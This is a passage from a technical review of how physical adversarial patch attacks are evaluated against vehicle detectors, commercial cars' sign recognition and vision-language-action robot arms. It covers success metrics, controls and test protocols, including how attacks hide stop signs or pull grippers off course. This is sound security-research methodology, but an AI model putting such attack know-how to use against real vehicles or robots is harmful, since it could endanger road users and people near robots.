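Shrestha and colleagues combined the clean check with a size-matched control in their 2026 study of vehicle-roof decals. A vehicle counted only if the model found it in the clean image. For a segmentation model, the area shared by the predicted and true regions had to be at least half the total area they covered together. A detector's box had to meet the same limit with a confidence of at least 0.5. The attack success rate was the share of these eligible cases in which the attack caused a failure, as in the formula from Eykholt and colleagues.

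If there are no eligible cases, the rate is 0/0, which Shrestha and colleagues report as undefined. This happened with CLIPSeg, which found no vehicles in the clean images when prompted with "a vehicle seen from above". Reporting zero would have made a model that found no vehicles look completely robust.

They then subtract the failure rate with the control:

$$
\text{net} = \mathrm{ASR}_{\text{attack}} - \mathrm{ASR}_{\text{control}}
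$$

The table shows results for the patch made with measured printer colours. The control was the unoptimised cargo marking that the patch was based on, pasted at the same size onto the same vehicles. ASR is the attack success rate. The net values were calculated from unrounded rates.

| Model | Attack | Control | Net | Control as a share of the attack rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCOS (detector) | 0.053 | 0.049 | 0.004 | 92% |
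| YOLOv8n (detector) | 0.041 | 0.037 | 0.005 | 90% |
| RetinaNet (detector) | 0.051 | 0.034 | 0.017 | 67% |
| Faster R-CNN (detector) | 0.029 | 0.011 | 0.018 | 38% |
| CLIPSeg, "a parked car" | 0.421 | 0.370 | 0.051 | 88% |
| DeepLabv3-R101 (segmentation) | 0.768 | 0.173 | 0.596 | 23% |

Shrestha and colleagues conclude that between half and nine tenths of raw success against the detectors came from the mere presence of an object. That fits three of the four detectors, but for Faster R-CNN the share was only a little over a third. All four attack rates are very low, so a control failure rate of a few per cent makes up a large share of them. The same control rate would hardly matter for an attack that succeeded 90% of the time. CLIPSeg is more worrying because its raw rate was high, at 42%, but the optimised pattern accounted for only 5 points of that.

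The net result also depends heavily on which control the tester chooses. On SegFormer-B0, the optimised patch had a success rate of 0.127, the unoptimised marking 0.001, and a plain grey square of the same size 0.082. Subtracting the marking's rate leaves about 0.126, so almost all of the effect seems to come from the optimisation, while subtracting the grey square's rate leaves only 0.045. Both figures are correct, but they support different claims. The first compares the patch with a similar-looking marking, and the second compares it with the simplest object an attacker could use. A report should therefore include at least one blank control and one patterned control, and give the raw rates so that readers can do either subtraction.

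Tests with control objects still need a no-object baseline, because an object can help the model. SegFormer-B0 often missed much of a box truck's plain body. A grey square on the roof improved the overlap with the true outline for 96% of the truck's eligible images, by an average of 0.085. The unoptimised marking improved it by 0.153 and the optimised patch by 0.128. The model therefore outlined the truck slightly worse with the patch than with the marking, but still better than with a bare roof.

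Subtracting the grey patch's failure rate from the optimised patch's can also understate an attack. *A Unified Evaluation Framework of Physical Adversarial Robustness* (2026) proposes a conditional attack success rate, which counts only images in which the model still finds the person behind a grey patch. Suppose a grey patch causes failures in 60 of 100 images and an optimised one in 90. Subtraction gives 30 percentage points. But the model still found the person behind the grey patch in only 40 images, and the optimised patch must have caused failures in at least 30 of those, so the conditional rate is at least 75%. The paper also points out that covering a person's centre harms precise models the most, because a tightly drawn box loses overlap more easily than a loose one. A ranking by raw success would penalise those models for their precision.

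The conditional rate suits digital patches, where the same image always gives the same result, but it can mislead in physical tests because captures vary. Suppose a device randomly misses half of all captures, whether they show the optimised patch or the grey control. Net attack success is correctly zero, but the conditional rate is 50%, because the device misses the patch in half of the cases where it succeeded with the control. Net attack success is therefore the safer main measure for physical trials, and the conditional rate can be reported alongside it where the control causes many failures.

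The same problem affects a clean check based on a single capture. If a device finds a bare sign in 60% of captures, a harmless patch will appear to succeed in 40% of the cases that pass the check. A harmless control will appear to succeed at the same rate, so subtracting its rate from the patch's removes the error on average.

### Which cases the clean check leaves

The cases that pass the clean check may not represent the rest. In the clean images, DeepLabv3-R101 found only 678 of the 2,534 vehicles (27%), while two other segmentation models, FCN-R50 and SegFormer-B2, found 85% to 88%. DeepLabv3-R101's net of 0.596 is the highest in the study and more than three times FCN-R50's 0.181, so DeepLabv3-R101 seems far more vulnerable.

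The patch caused about the same number of extra failures in both models. For DeepLabv3-R101, a net of 0.596 on 678 vehicles is about 404 extra failures, or 16% of all 2,534 vehicles. For FCN-R50, the figure is 15% to 16%. DeepLabv3-R101 had far fewer correct answers to begin with, and its net measures how fragile those answers were. The share of all vehicles is the better measure of how much the attack changed overall.

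The selection can bias the rate in either direction. If the eligible vehicles are mostly the largest and clearest ones, the attack will look weaker than it would on a typical vehicle. If many only just passed the check, almost any object could cause a failure. The control results suggest that DeepLabv3-R101 had the second problem. The unoptimised marking caused failures in 17% of eligible cases for that model, but in about 1% or fewer for the other five standard segmentation models.

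Physical tests can leave too few eligible cases to support a success rate. When Shrestha and colleagues photographed printed decals on model vehicles, the segmentation model passed the clean check in only 5 of 24 frames, all from the furthest camera position. They called the success rate undefined, although their formula gives a rate for any number of cases above zero. Withholding the rate was sensible, because five frames from one distance are weak evidence about the other distances. It would be better to set a minimum number of eligible cases before the test. Shrestha and colleagues recommend running the clean check before a session, while there is still time to change the setup.

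The report should give the number of eligible cases beside every success rate, broken down by distance and angle. Two patches tested on the same model with the same clean captures share the same eligible cases, so differences in eligibility mainly affect comparisons between models. For those, testers can add a comparison limited to the cases that are eligible for both models. If one model has 90 eligible positions out of 100 and another has 30, that comparison covers at most 30 positions, which the report should list.

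## Tests on moving vehicles

The share of fooled frames poorly predicts how a moving car will behave, because tracking, voting over several frames and stored signs can all cancel out individual errors. The car also needs room to brake, so an error far from a stop sign can matter more than one close to it.

In a simplified example, a car approaches a stop sign at 30 mph, and its camera records 20 frames a second, or one every 0.67 m. The sign is in range from 45 m to 4 m, which gives about 61 frames. The tracker starts following an object after four detections in a row and drops it after six misses in a row. The car needs 15 m to stop, so only the first 45 frames can help it stop in time.

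Ranking patches by the share of frames they fool can put a harmless patch above one that keeps the car from stopping. Suppose that with one patch the detector finds the sign in the first four of the 61 frames and in every sixth frame after that. The patch fools 48 frames (79%), but the tracker never drops the sign and the car stops. A second patch hides the sign in the first 45 frames and fails in the last 16. It fools only 74% of the frames, but the car does not stop.

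### From missed signs to missed stops

Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, tested whether published attacks on stop signs would make an automated car fail to stop. They printed altered signs at full size, placed them at the roadside and filmed them with a phone over nine distance bands from 45 m to 4 m. For each band, they measured how often a detector found the sign. They then ran a driving simulator that randomly deleted detections of the sign to match these rates. The simulated car had a tracker, a route planner from the Baidu Apollo driving system, and standard speed and steering controllers. They ran each attack 10 times at each of three speeds, from 25 to 35 mph.

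At speeds where the car reliably stopped for a clean sign, no attack made it cross the stop line, even though the strongest attack had an average success rate of 71.2% against the detector alone. Wang and colleagues attribute this to braking distance. The car needs about 15 m to stop from 30 mph, and under one attack YOLOv3 still detected the sign in 90.4% of frames between 15 and 20 m, so the system was tracking the sign in time to stop.

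The published detection rates suggest another explanation. The 71.2% is an average over all nine bands, without checking whether the clean sign was detected in each one, and YOLOv2 never detected the clean sign beyond 20 m. The table averages the clean sign's results in the same way. RP₂ is an attack by Eykholt and colleagues, and SIB and FTE are later attacks by other teams.

| Detector | Attack | Altered sign missed | Clean sign missed | Difference |
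|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv2 | RP₂ | 71.2% | 66.4% | 4.8 points |
| YOLOv3 | SIB | 53.1% | 44.5% | 8.6 points |
| YOLOv3 | FTE | 53.3% | 44.5% | 8.8 points |
| YOLOv5 | FTE | 41.0% | 26.0% | 15.0 points |
| Faster R-CNN | SIB | 5.2% | 0% | 5.2 points |

The attack with the highest success rate caused the smallest increase in missed detections over the clean sign. Between 10 and 20 m, YOLOv2 detected the altered sign slightly more often than the clean one. Much of the apparent gap between attack success against a detector and against a whole car therefore comes from how the study counted success rather than from tracking or braking.

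The absence of violations also depends on how hard the car brakes. The stopping distance is

$$
d = \frac{v^2}{2a}
$$

where *v* is the speed and *a* is the deceleration. At 35 mph (15.6 m/s), a car that brakes at 6.0 m/s² needs about 20 m, but one that brakes at 3.4 m/s² needs 36 m and has to recognise the sign much earlier. With the gentler braking, FTE caused violations in 20% of runs on YOLOv5, and in 50% with the tracker settings of another driving system. The paper's table for these settings has no clean runs. At 35 to 40 m YOLOv5 found the clean sign in only 25% of frames, so the car might sometimes have run a clean sign too.

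The random deletions may have made the attacks look weaker than they are. If a patch hides a sign in 60% of frames and each frame is independent, the detector has a 0.6⁶, or about 5%, chance of missing six given frames in a row. When a vehicle really drives towards a sign, neighbouring frames look alike, so misses tend to come in long stretches, which make a tracker drop an object.

The most important distances are those between the furthest point at which the detector can find a clean sign and the last point at which the car can still stop. When the team redesigned the patches to work in this range, the car failed to stop at the sign in about 70% of runs on average. An existing attack on pedestrian detection, a patterned T-shirt, caused collisions in 47% of simulated runs without any redesign, although the paper gives no collision rate for a plain shirt. The finding that existing attacks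 have no effect on the car therefore holds only for stop signs, and only under the study's main settings.

### Four commercial cars

Much of the same team then tested real cars in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024). They used four car models from 2023 and 2024, which they call C1 to C4. Two of the cars recognise stop signs and three recognise speed limit signs, which gave five functions to attack.

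The team had no access to the cars' software. It re-created RP₂, SIB and FTE, and used each to design patterns against two public detectors, YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN. This produced six altered stop signs and six altered 25 mph signs. The team tested five functions with six altered signs each, for a total of 30 combinations, and drove past each altered sign three times. It also drove past each clean sign three times.

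All runs took place on the empty roof of a parking structure on sunny afternoons between 1 and 4 pm, in light of 25,000 to 30,000 lux. The signs stood where US traffic rules would put them. Each run started about 50 m away, too far for the car to recognise a clean sign, and the car drove at 5 mph, the site's speed limit.

Wang and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the car's display did not show the sign when the driver would need it. A stop sign had to appear on the display before the car passed the sign. A speed limit had to appear as the car passed, because all three cars show a new limit only once they are halfway past the sign.

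| Function | Clean sign displayed | Altered signs that stayed hidden | Stores signs? |
|---|---|---|---|
| C1, stop | 3 of 3 runs | 0 of 6 | No |
| C2, stop | 3 of 3 runs | 2 of 6, each in all 3 runs | Yes |
| C2, speed limit | 3 of 3 runs | 0 of 6 | Yes |
| C3, speed limit | 3 of 3 runs | 0 of 6 | Yes |
| C4, speed limit | 3 of 3 runs | 0 of 6 | Yes |

The attack had no effect in 28 of the 30 combinations and worked every time in the other two, so the overall success rate was 6.67%. The original papers reported an average of 51.6% on models that the attacks were not designed for. These figures aren't directly comparable, because the 6.67% is based on whole passes in cars, while the original papers scored individual frames on research models.

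The earlier rates also did not predict which attack would work. One RP₂ pattern hid the stop sign from C2 every time, although RP₂ had the lowest rate, at 18.9%. FTE had the highest rate, at 89.8%, but hid nothing from any car.

The test used 14 signs, two clean and 12 altered. C2 recognised four of the six altered stop signs, so not just any pattern will hide a stop sign from it. But the test had no size-matched control, so we can't tell whether the two successful patterns worked because of their design or only because of their size.

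Three runs can also miss a moderately effective attack. An attack that works in a third of passes has a 30% chance of failing three times in a row. The team argues that more runs would probably not have changed the results, since the car has many chances to detect the sign in each pass. Three runs with every sign already took more than two hours per car, and the light would have changed during a much longer session.

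The paper estimates that its results apply to at least 33.2% of the cars with sign recognition sold in the US in 2023. To get that figure, the team added up the sales of five brands, although it tested cars from only four, and assumed that one model represents its whole brand. The results are better read as evidence about the four cars tested.

### Signs that stay in memory

Wang and colleagues suspected that the cars were storing signs, and tested this without any attack. They parked each car, showed it a clean sign at the roadside for one or three seconds, and then hid the sign. After 20, 40 or 60 seconds, they drove the car past the place where the sign had stood. C2, C3 and C4 behaved as if the sign were still there in every run, while C1 never did. Ordinary trackers keep a missing object for about three seconds at most.

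This kind of memory makes a sign harder to hide, because one brief detection can undo a long series of misses. It also makes a false sign easier to plant, because one brief success is enough. As a simplified example, suppose an approach has 10 independent detection moments, and an attack succeeds at each with a probability of 0.9. Hiding a sign requires success at all 10, which has a probability of 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35. Planting a false sign requires at least one success, which has a probability of 1 − 0.1¹⁰, or almost exactly 1.

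The paper turns this reasoning into two metrics, SysHA for hiding attacks and SysAA for attacks that make a false sign appear:

$$
\mathrm{SysHA} = \prod_{i=1}^{n} f_i^{\,d/(nvt)}, \qquad \mathrm{SysAA} = 1 - \prod_{i=1}^{n} (1 - g_i)^{\,d/(nvt)}
$$

Here *d* is the distance over which the detector can find the clean sign, divided into *n* equal segments. In segment *i*, *f*ᵢ is the share of frames in which the hiding attack works and *g*ᵢ is the share in which the false sign appears. The car's speed is *v*, and *t* is the shortest time in which the system can store a sign. The car travels *vt* in that time, so there are *d*/(*vt*) detection moments in the whole approach and *d*/(*nvt*) in each segment.

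The team calculated SysHA from outdoor measurements of printed stop signs on research detectors. It averaged the results over speeds of 25 to 35 mph and over storage times from 0.05 to 1 second, because the cars' true storage time is unknown.

| Attack | Frames fooled, detector it was designed for | SysHA | Frames fooled, six other detectors | SysHA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RP₂ | 56.8% | 6.6% | 42.6% | 14.5% |
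| SIB | 87.1% | 45.1% | 38.9% | 12.4% |
| FTE | 47.5% | 5.2% | 35.7% | 11.0% |

A low success rate over one stretch of distance is enough to give a hiding attack a low SysHA. RP₂ fooled its own detector in only 10% of frames between 5 and 10 m, which pulls its SysHA far below its average. If the detector never detects the clean sign in some distant segment, that segment counts as a perfect success. This wrongly raises the average but leaves SysHA unchanged, because it multiplies the product by 1. The paper suggests that these attacks may not count as effective once memory is taken into account. That is fair for RP₂ and FTE, but SIB's 45.1% would still be a serious failure rate for detecting a stop sign.

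The order reverses for false signs. SIB's false-sign attack succeeded in only about a third as many frames as its hiding attack, but its SysAA was 87.6%. That percentage is a prediction, since the team did not test the cars with false signs.

Both formulas treat the detection moments as independent. If success depends mainly on something that stays the same throughout a pass, such as the light or the print, the attack succeeds or fails at all of those moments together. In the simplified example, the chance of hiding the sign could then be as high as 0.9 instead of 0.35. Real values probably lie between these two.

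Many of the attacks on the cars may have failed simply because the patterns did not carry over to the cars' detectors. Memory of signs can't explain all of the results, because none of the six altered stop signs fooled C1, which stores nothing, and two patterns fooled C2 every time even though it stores signs.

The low speed may also have helped the cars. The last 50 m take 22 seconds at 5 mph but only 3.2 seconds at 35 mph. With a storage time of one second and an attack that fools 90% of frames throughout, SysHA is 9% at 5 mph and 71% at 35 mph. On cars that store signs, a rooftop test could therefore miss an attack that would often work at road speed.

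### Earlier and newer vehicle tests

*Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (Morgulis, Kreines and colleagues, 2019) reports a much higher success rate on a production car. The researchers altered speed limit signs so that a car would read a different limit. They placed clean and altered signs around a closed track in Israel and drove several laps at 30 to 70 km/h, varying the car's position in the lane. The light also changed during the session, which lasted several hours. They read the car's output from its CAN bus, the network that connects its computers, and recorded the drive with a dashboard camera because they couldn't get the car's own video.

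About 40% of the printed signs fooled the car, and those that did fooled it on almost every lap. The team had selected these signs from roughly 1,500 designs. It displayed the designs on a television, photographed them from several positions and tested the photographs on a separate classifier. About 100 designs passed, and the team chose the final set from these by hand, so the 40% is the success rate of the best candidates rather than of a typical design.

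Morgulis and colleagues also scored the outcomes differently. They counted a pass as a success if the car showed the attacker's chosen speed limit, and as a failure if it showed the correct limit or nothing. The commercial-car study would have counted showing nothing as a success. Sometimes the sign-recognition system froze for about a minute, which Morgulis and colleagues counted as a success. At 50 km/h, a car travels more than 800 m in that time and could miss several other signs, so a tester should restart the system and repeat any passes that the freeze affected.

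When a car stores its readings of speed signs, the result of an attack that alters a sign may depend on which reading the car keeps. The attack has to work at long range if the car keeps its first reading, or just before the car passes the sign if later readings replace earlier ones. Neither of the two vehicle studies tested this.

*Beyond Crash* (2026) tested a self-steering vehicle with a sequence of patches, displayed on a phone screen, that were meant to steer it left, straight and right. The vehicle followed the whole sequence in both test environments. The paper compares steering angles over time with and without the attack, which shows when the vehicle responded and how strongly. Because the patches were on a lit screen, the result may not hold for printed ones.

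Nguyen, Lee and Husain (2026), in *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms*, tested small research vehicles in 13-second runs, with five seconds of normal driving followed by eight under attack. Most of the attacks changed data inside the vehicle's computer, but one projected false lane lines onto the floor. The team logged steering, processing time and frame rate, so they could tell a misread scene from a slow computer. Starting the attack at a fixed time puts it at the same place on the track only if the vehicle's speed is the same in every run. After five seconds, a vehicle at 1 m/s has travelled 5 m and one at 2 m/s has travelled 10 m. Triggering the attack at a position marker on the track would be more reliable.

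*MetAdv* (2025) describes a platform that connects a driving simulator to a real vehicle. Testers can use it to study the vehicle's reactions before setting up a full outdoor test, but a patch that exists only in the simulator is never printed or captured through a real lens.

### What official braking tests offer

Test procedures for automatic emergency braking set much stricter requirements for how the car drives. The table compares Euro NCAP's *Crash Avoidance Frontal Collisions Protocol* (2025), in use since January 2026, with the US rule, *Standard No. 127; Automatic emergency braking systems for light vehicles*, as published in the eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations. The US rule applies to most new light vehicles from September 2029.

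| Condition | Euro NCAP | US Standard No. 127 |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | No more than 1.0 km/h above the target | Within 1.6 km/h |
| Sideways deviation | Up to 0.05 m, or 0.10 m in a turn | Up to 0.3 m |
| Yaw rate (how fast the car turns) | Up to 1.0° per second | Up to 1.0° per second |
| Start of the controlled approach | Usually 4 seconds before the expected collision | 5 seconds before it, for a stationary car ahead |
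| Low sun | No driving towards or away from direct sun | No driving within 25° of the sun's or the opposite direction when the sun is below 15° |

These tolerances are a good starting point for patch tests. When the sign is 10 m ahead, a sideways error of 0.3 m changes the viewing angle by about 1.7°, and an error of 0.05 m changes it by 0.3°. The US limit is probably enough for most of the approach, as long as the tester logs the actual position. The same error changes the angle more close to the sign, so the stricter limit is safer there.

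Euro NCAP requires the laboratory to record the motion of the car and the target at least 100 times a second, with synchronised clocks. It selects some of the test points at random, so a manufacturer can't prepare for only those. Patch testers can do the same by finalising the patch before randomly drawing speeds and lane positions from a published list.

Euro NCAP's rule on repeat runs is less suitable for patch tests. If a car misses its predicted result in a test without added complications, Euro NCAP allows two more runs, and the car passes if both succeed. A car that brakes correctly in 70% of runs would therefore pass about 85% of the time. That may be reasonable for a safety rating, but repeating only the runs with unwelcome results would bias an estimate of attack success, so a patch test should count every valid run.

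Tests of printed patches also need tighter limits on light. The US rule, like Euro NCAP, accepts any daylight above about 2,000 lux, which includes both overcast skies and full sun. A braking dummy may look much the same to the car across that range, while a printed patch may look different. The rooftop test's window of 25,000 to 30,000 lux is a better model.

The US rule also requires a test for unnecessary braking. The car drives over a steel plate like those used to cover roadworks, and the system must not add 0.25 g or more to the driver's braking. Tests of false-sign attacks need a similar measure, because the attack may cause a sudden stop on an empty road.

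### A drive-by trial, step by step

The following procedure combines these rules with lessons from the vehicle studies.

1. **Close the site.** Keep other traffic and pedestrians out, and make sure that nobody on a public road can see the altered signs. Put each sign at the roadside, where a driver would meet it.
2. **Set the start.** Drive past the clean sign several times to find the furthest distance at which the car recognises it, and start every run from a mark beyond that distance.
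3. **Fix the approach.** Choose the speed and lane position, with tolerances for both. Decide whether a run is valid from the motion log alone, before looking at what the car recognised.
4. **Mix the order.** Draw up a random sequence of passes with the clean sign, the altered sign, the size-matched control and no sign at all. A pass without a sign shows whether the car is using a stored sign or map data. A second person should change the signs, so that the driver doesn't know which one is up.
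5. **Clear the memory.** After each run, drive past the sign and check that the display has returned to normal. If it hasn't, restart the system.
6. **Synchronise the logs.** Record position, speed, braking, the car's output and a forward video against one clock. If the CAN bus is inaccessible, film the dashboard display. Measure the light at the face of the sign.
7. **Define the outcomes.** Before the first run, decide what counts as a correct response, a wrong sign, no response and a frozen system, and record each separately. Also fix the end of the run, such as the moment the car stops or crosses the stop line.
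8. **Plan the intervention.** Keep a safety driver in the car, and use an empty junction or a soft target so that the car can fail without hurting anyone.

The intervention point needs planning because a human driver can end the test too early. Euro NCAP assumes a reaction time of 1.2 seconds in its warning tests. At 30 mph a car travels 16 m in that time and needs another 15 m to stop, so a driver has to decide to brake 31 m before the line, while the car's own system could still stop from 15 m. In some of its motorcycle tests, Euro NCAP lets a robot brake at the last point at which the car can still avoid entering the motorcycle's path, which gives the system as long as possible to respond. If the robot has to brake in a patch test, the tester should record that the car failed to stop by itself, because discarding the run would remove the cases in which the attack was most dangerous.

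## Tests on robots that act on what they see

A robot arm that misjudges the position of a cup moves its gripper to the wrong place, and every later image shows the result. But a car approaching a sign gets much the same views whether or not it reads the sign correctly, at least until it should brake. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents*, point out that a small error at one step can change the next observation and grow over a long task. The error can also shrink, because the robot may correct its course when it gets a new image.

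A simple model shows how much this matters:

$$
e_{t+1} = k\,e_t + d
$$

Suppose a robot is reaching for a cup, and a patch pushes its gripper a further distance *d* = 1 cm off the proper path at each step. Let *k* be the share of the existing error that remains after the robot reacts to the new image. If the robot corrects half of its error each time (*k* = 0.5), the error levels off at 2 cm and the gripper may still grasp the cup. After ten steps, the error reaches 10 cm if the robot makes no correction (*k* = 1), and 26 cm if being off course makes the next movement worse (*k* = 1.2). A tester who pastes the patch into a recording of a clean run can estimate *d* but not *k*, because the recording keeps showing the view from the correct path.

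Lee, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Patch*, found a large effect of this kind in simulation. They put adversarial textures on objects near a gripper with a camera on its wrist. The robot missed its goal in 15% of runs when they designed the texture only to disrupt its movements, and in 82% when they designed it to pull the gripper towards the object. They explain that with the first texture, the object soon left the camera's view and the robot recovered, while moving towards the object kept it in view.

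Some models predict a series of actions from one image. A robot that carries out the whole series before using a new image can't correct an error until the series ends, so the tester should log how many actions the robot takes per image.

### From images to movements

Most of the recent robot studies attack vision-language-action (VLA) models. A VLA model takes a camera image and a written instruction, such as "put the ranch bottle into the pot", and outputs the robot's next movement, usually a small shift and rotation of the gripper and a command to open or close it. OpenVLA is a widely used open VLA model. These models don't have to output a bounding box or label that testers could check, so testers judge an attack mainly by what the arm does.

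Researchers often run these models in LIBERO, a simulator with four groups of ten household tasks. This has led to a confusing use of the word "physical". *When Robots Obey the Patch* (Lu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) and *Hidden in Plain Sight* both have results tables with columns headed "physical". The patches in those columns come from models trained on recordings of real robots, but the tests took place in LIBERO, without a printed patch, camera or real arm.

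### Setting up a trial

One trial runs from a full reset to a stopping point fixed in advance. *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science* (2024), a guide to evaluating robot software, includes an example that is a good template. The evaluators compared two versions of the software on ten starting layouts, running each version twice per layout. They restored each layout by overlaying a reference image on the camera view and moving the objects until the two images matched. A patch test should also use marked positions for the arm and the patch stand.

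The instruction should have the same wording in every run, because it is part of the model's input. The time limit should be long enough for almost every clean run that would succeed to finish. Success should be defined as a visible end state. In the guide's example, the energy bar had to be on the wooden tray and the tray on the table. Collisions did not count as failures in that example. This is reasonable for comparing software, but it would hide an important effect of an attack, so a patch test should record collisions separately.

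Alternating the conditions matters even more for robots than for cameras. *Mulligan* (2026) relays a case in which a robot policy (the software that chooses the movements) succeeded in 13 of 20 runs, then in 0 of 8 from identical starting layouts after an unrelated change to the laboratory. If the first 20 runs had been the clean condition and the next eight the attacked one, the patch would have looked highly effective. For *The Gaussian Is Enough* (2026), researchers ran every version in random order on one layout before moving to the next. A patch tester can do the same with three conditions: no patch, a size-matched control and the optimised patch. Ten layouts and two rounds give 60 runs, 20 per condition. According to *Beyond Binary Success* (2026), tests of robot manipulation often have only 10 to 60 trials.

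Judging the outcome blind is harder than in a software comparison, because anyone in the room can see the patch. Three precautions help:

- The person who resets the objects finishes before a second person uncovers the patch, so that knowing the condition can't affect the layout.
- The second person removes the patch after the run, and a third judges success from a photograph of the final state.
- For collisions and near misses, the judge watches a video in which a grey box hides the place where the patch would be, in clean runs as well.

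The arm also needs limits on force and speed, since the test is meant to make it misbehave. *ScaleEvals* (2026), which ran arms with little human help, limited their speed and force, defined zones they could not enter, put up acrylic barriers and kept a remote operator ready to intervene. These limits can change the result, because an arm that stops at a force limit may never knock over the glass it was pushing. The tester should use the same limits in every condition and count a safety stop as an outcome instead of discarding the run.

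### Four experiments on real robots

The largest of these experiments, by runs per task, is by Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics*. They mounted an 18 cm printed patch on a rigid support, facing an overhead camera, and ran OpenVLA on an industrial arm. They ran each of two tasks 50 times without the patch and 50 times with it. Lu and colleagues ran three tasks three times with a patch, and every run failed. They correctly call the result qualitative.

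| Study | Robot and camera | Real runs | Clean success | Result with the attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Arm, overhead camera | 50 per task and condition | 72% and 58% | Success fell to 12% and 8% |
| Lu and colleagues | Arm | Three tasks, three times | No rate reported | All runs failed |
| *Hidden in Plain Sight* | Arm, one fixed camera | One task, number not reported | One run shown | Arm stopped while the patch was in view |
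| Lee and colleagues | Mobile robot, wrist camera | 30 per object and setting | No rate reported | Robot missed its goal in 60% to 77% of runs |

None of the four studies reports an unoptimised control on the real robot. Wang and colleagues' drops of 60 and 50 percentage points are large enough to be convincing evidence that the patch and its support disrupted the arm, but without that control they don't show how much of the drop was due to the pattern. Wang and colleagues also don't report whether they alternated clean and attacked runs.

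Lu and colleagues also conclude from three videos that the patch's position does not matter. *One Patch, Many Policies* gives much stronger evidence that position can matter, although from simulation and with different patches. A model called FastWAM completed 32.5% of tasks when a patch was under the object the robot had to handle, and 73% to 86% when the same patch was at three other places on the table. The researchers also report that printed versions of their patches disrupted a real robot, but they leave the protocol and detailed results to a supplement.

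Lee and colleagues tested a cube and a cylinder in two settings with different goal objects. They combined five gripper starting positions with six object positions, which gave 30 real runs for each row of the next table. They counted an object as "reached" if the gripper came within 10 cm of it and no other object was closer.

| Setting and object | Reached the adversarial object: simulated | Real | Missed the goal: simulated | Real |
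|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, cube | 71.6% | 60.0% | 80.6% | 73.3% |
| A, cylinder | 76.2% | 73.3% | 84.6% | 76.7% |
| B, cube | 72.8% | 50.0% | 83.0% | 60.0% |
| B, cylinder | 75.4% | 53.3% | 85.4% | 63.3% |

The simulator gave almost the same rates for both settings. On the real robot, the rate of missed goals was 7 to 8 percentage points lower than simulated in setting A but 22 to 23 points lower in setting B, so testing in only one setting would have poorly predicted the result in the other. The rate of reaching the adversarial object is more informative than the rate of missed goals, because a robot can miss its goal for many reasons, but few causes other than the attack would lead it to that object. Repeating the test with a plain object of the same shape would show how often the robot approaches it without the attack.

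The researchers then varied the light. Under five steady levels, from dim to bright, the robot missed its goal in 67% to 73% of runs in setting A. Under changing light from an LED monitor, it missed in only 50%. Lee and colleagues call the attack consistently effective under these conditions, which describes the results under steady light better than those under changing light. They don't report runs without the attack at each light level, so the light itself may have caused some of the failures.

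With a wrist camera, the viewing angle also affects the result. In simulation, a flat patch drew the gripper to it in 73% of runs at viewing angles below 10° but in only 11% above 70°. The textured object did so in 78% and 34% of runs, respectively. The arm's movements change this angle, so the tester needs to log it throughout the run.

### Inserting and removing the patch

For *Hidden in Plain Sight*, researchers tested a robot arm as it put a slice of bread into a basket. When they placed the printed patch in the camera's view, the arm stopped. It resumed when they took the patch away and stopped again when they put it back.

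This reversal is good evidence that something about inserting the patch stopped the arm. A slow change, such as a warming computer or a fading lamp, would not start and stop as the patch was inserted and removed. Coincidence is also less likely than in a simple before-and-after comparison. If an arm stalled at random in half of all periods, it would move, stop, move and stop in that order about once in 16 attempts. Repeating the sequence with randomly timed changes would make coincidence even less likely.

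A reversal does not show that the optimised pattern is responsible, because a blank sheet, or the hand holding it, might also stop the arm. Inserting an unoptimised patch in the same place and in the same way would test for this. The second insertion is not an independent trial, because the first determined the arm's starting position. The paper does not report the number of runs, so the demonstration shows that the effect can happen but not how often.

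The design works best for effects that can end, such as freezing or drifting to one side. Removing the patch doesn't reverse effects such as dropping a cup. It may also fail to restore a robot that stores what it has seen, as three of the four commercial cars did. In that case, misbehaviour that continues after removal would be a lasting effect of the patch, not evidence that it was harmless. The tester should record the delay between each change and the robot's response, and how the task ended.

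### Robots that often fail unaided

Even without an attack, robots fail much more often than the classifiers in most patch studies, so their failure rate under attack can mislead. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, the patch raised the arm's failure rate from 28% to 88% on the bottle task and from 42% to 92% on a task with a toy tiger. The patch therefore had a larger effect on the bottle task (60 points, compared with 50), even though the arm failed more often under attack on the tiger task.

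*Hidden in Plain Sight* includes a useful control, an unoptimised patch, but only in the LIBERO simulator and not on the real arm. OpenVLA failed 23.5% of simulated runs with no patch and 39.5% with the unoptimised one. With the paper's own patches it failed 79% to 100% of runs, so their patterns clearly mattered. With a rival attack, TMA-NES, it failed 42.3%, which is almost 19 points above the rate with no patch but less than 3 above the rate with the unoptimised patch. On two of the four task groups, it failed less often with TMA-NES than with the unoptimised patch (36% against 38%, and 60% against 67%).

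In the simulations in *One Patch, Many Policies*, the effect of a random patch, used as a control, depended heavily on the model controlling the robot. It cut FastWAM's average success rate from 95.5% to 62.25%, more than half the drop caused by the best optimised patch, but cut LaWAM's only from 99% to 92.25%. On one group of tasks, FastWAM did slightly better with one of the optimised patches (58%) than with the random one (55%).

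A report also has to make clear which runs a rate includes. Wang and colleagues define attack success in LIBERO as the share of runs that fail under attack, which should include runs that would have failed anyway. Yet they report only 12.0% for an earlier patch on the longest tasks, where *Hidden in Plain Sight* gives OpenVLA a failure rate of 46.3% with no patch. Perhaps Wang and colleagues counted only runs that the robot completed when it was not under attack. The number of successes on each task with and without the attack would settle the question.

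In *Not What You Asked For*, Iranmanesh and Liu (2026) used a simulated household robot to study stickers with printed words. The robot had to find an object, pick it up, carry it to a given place and put it down. Without any attack, it completed only 10 of 1,199 episodes.

| First step that failed without an attack | Episodes |
|---|---|
| Finding the object | 860 |
| Picking it up | 159 |
| Carrying it to the right place | 121 |
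| Putting it down | 49 |
| None | 10 |

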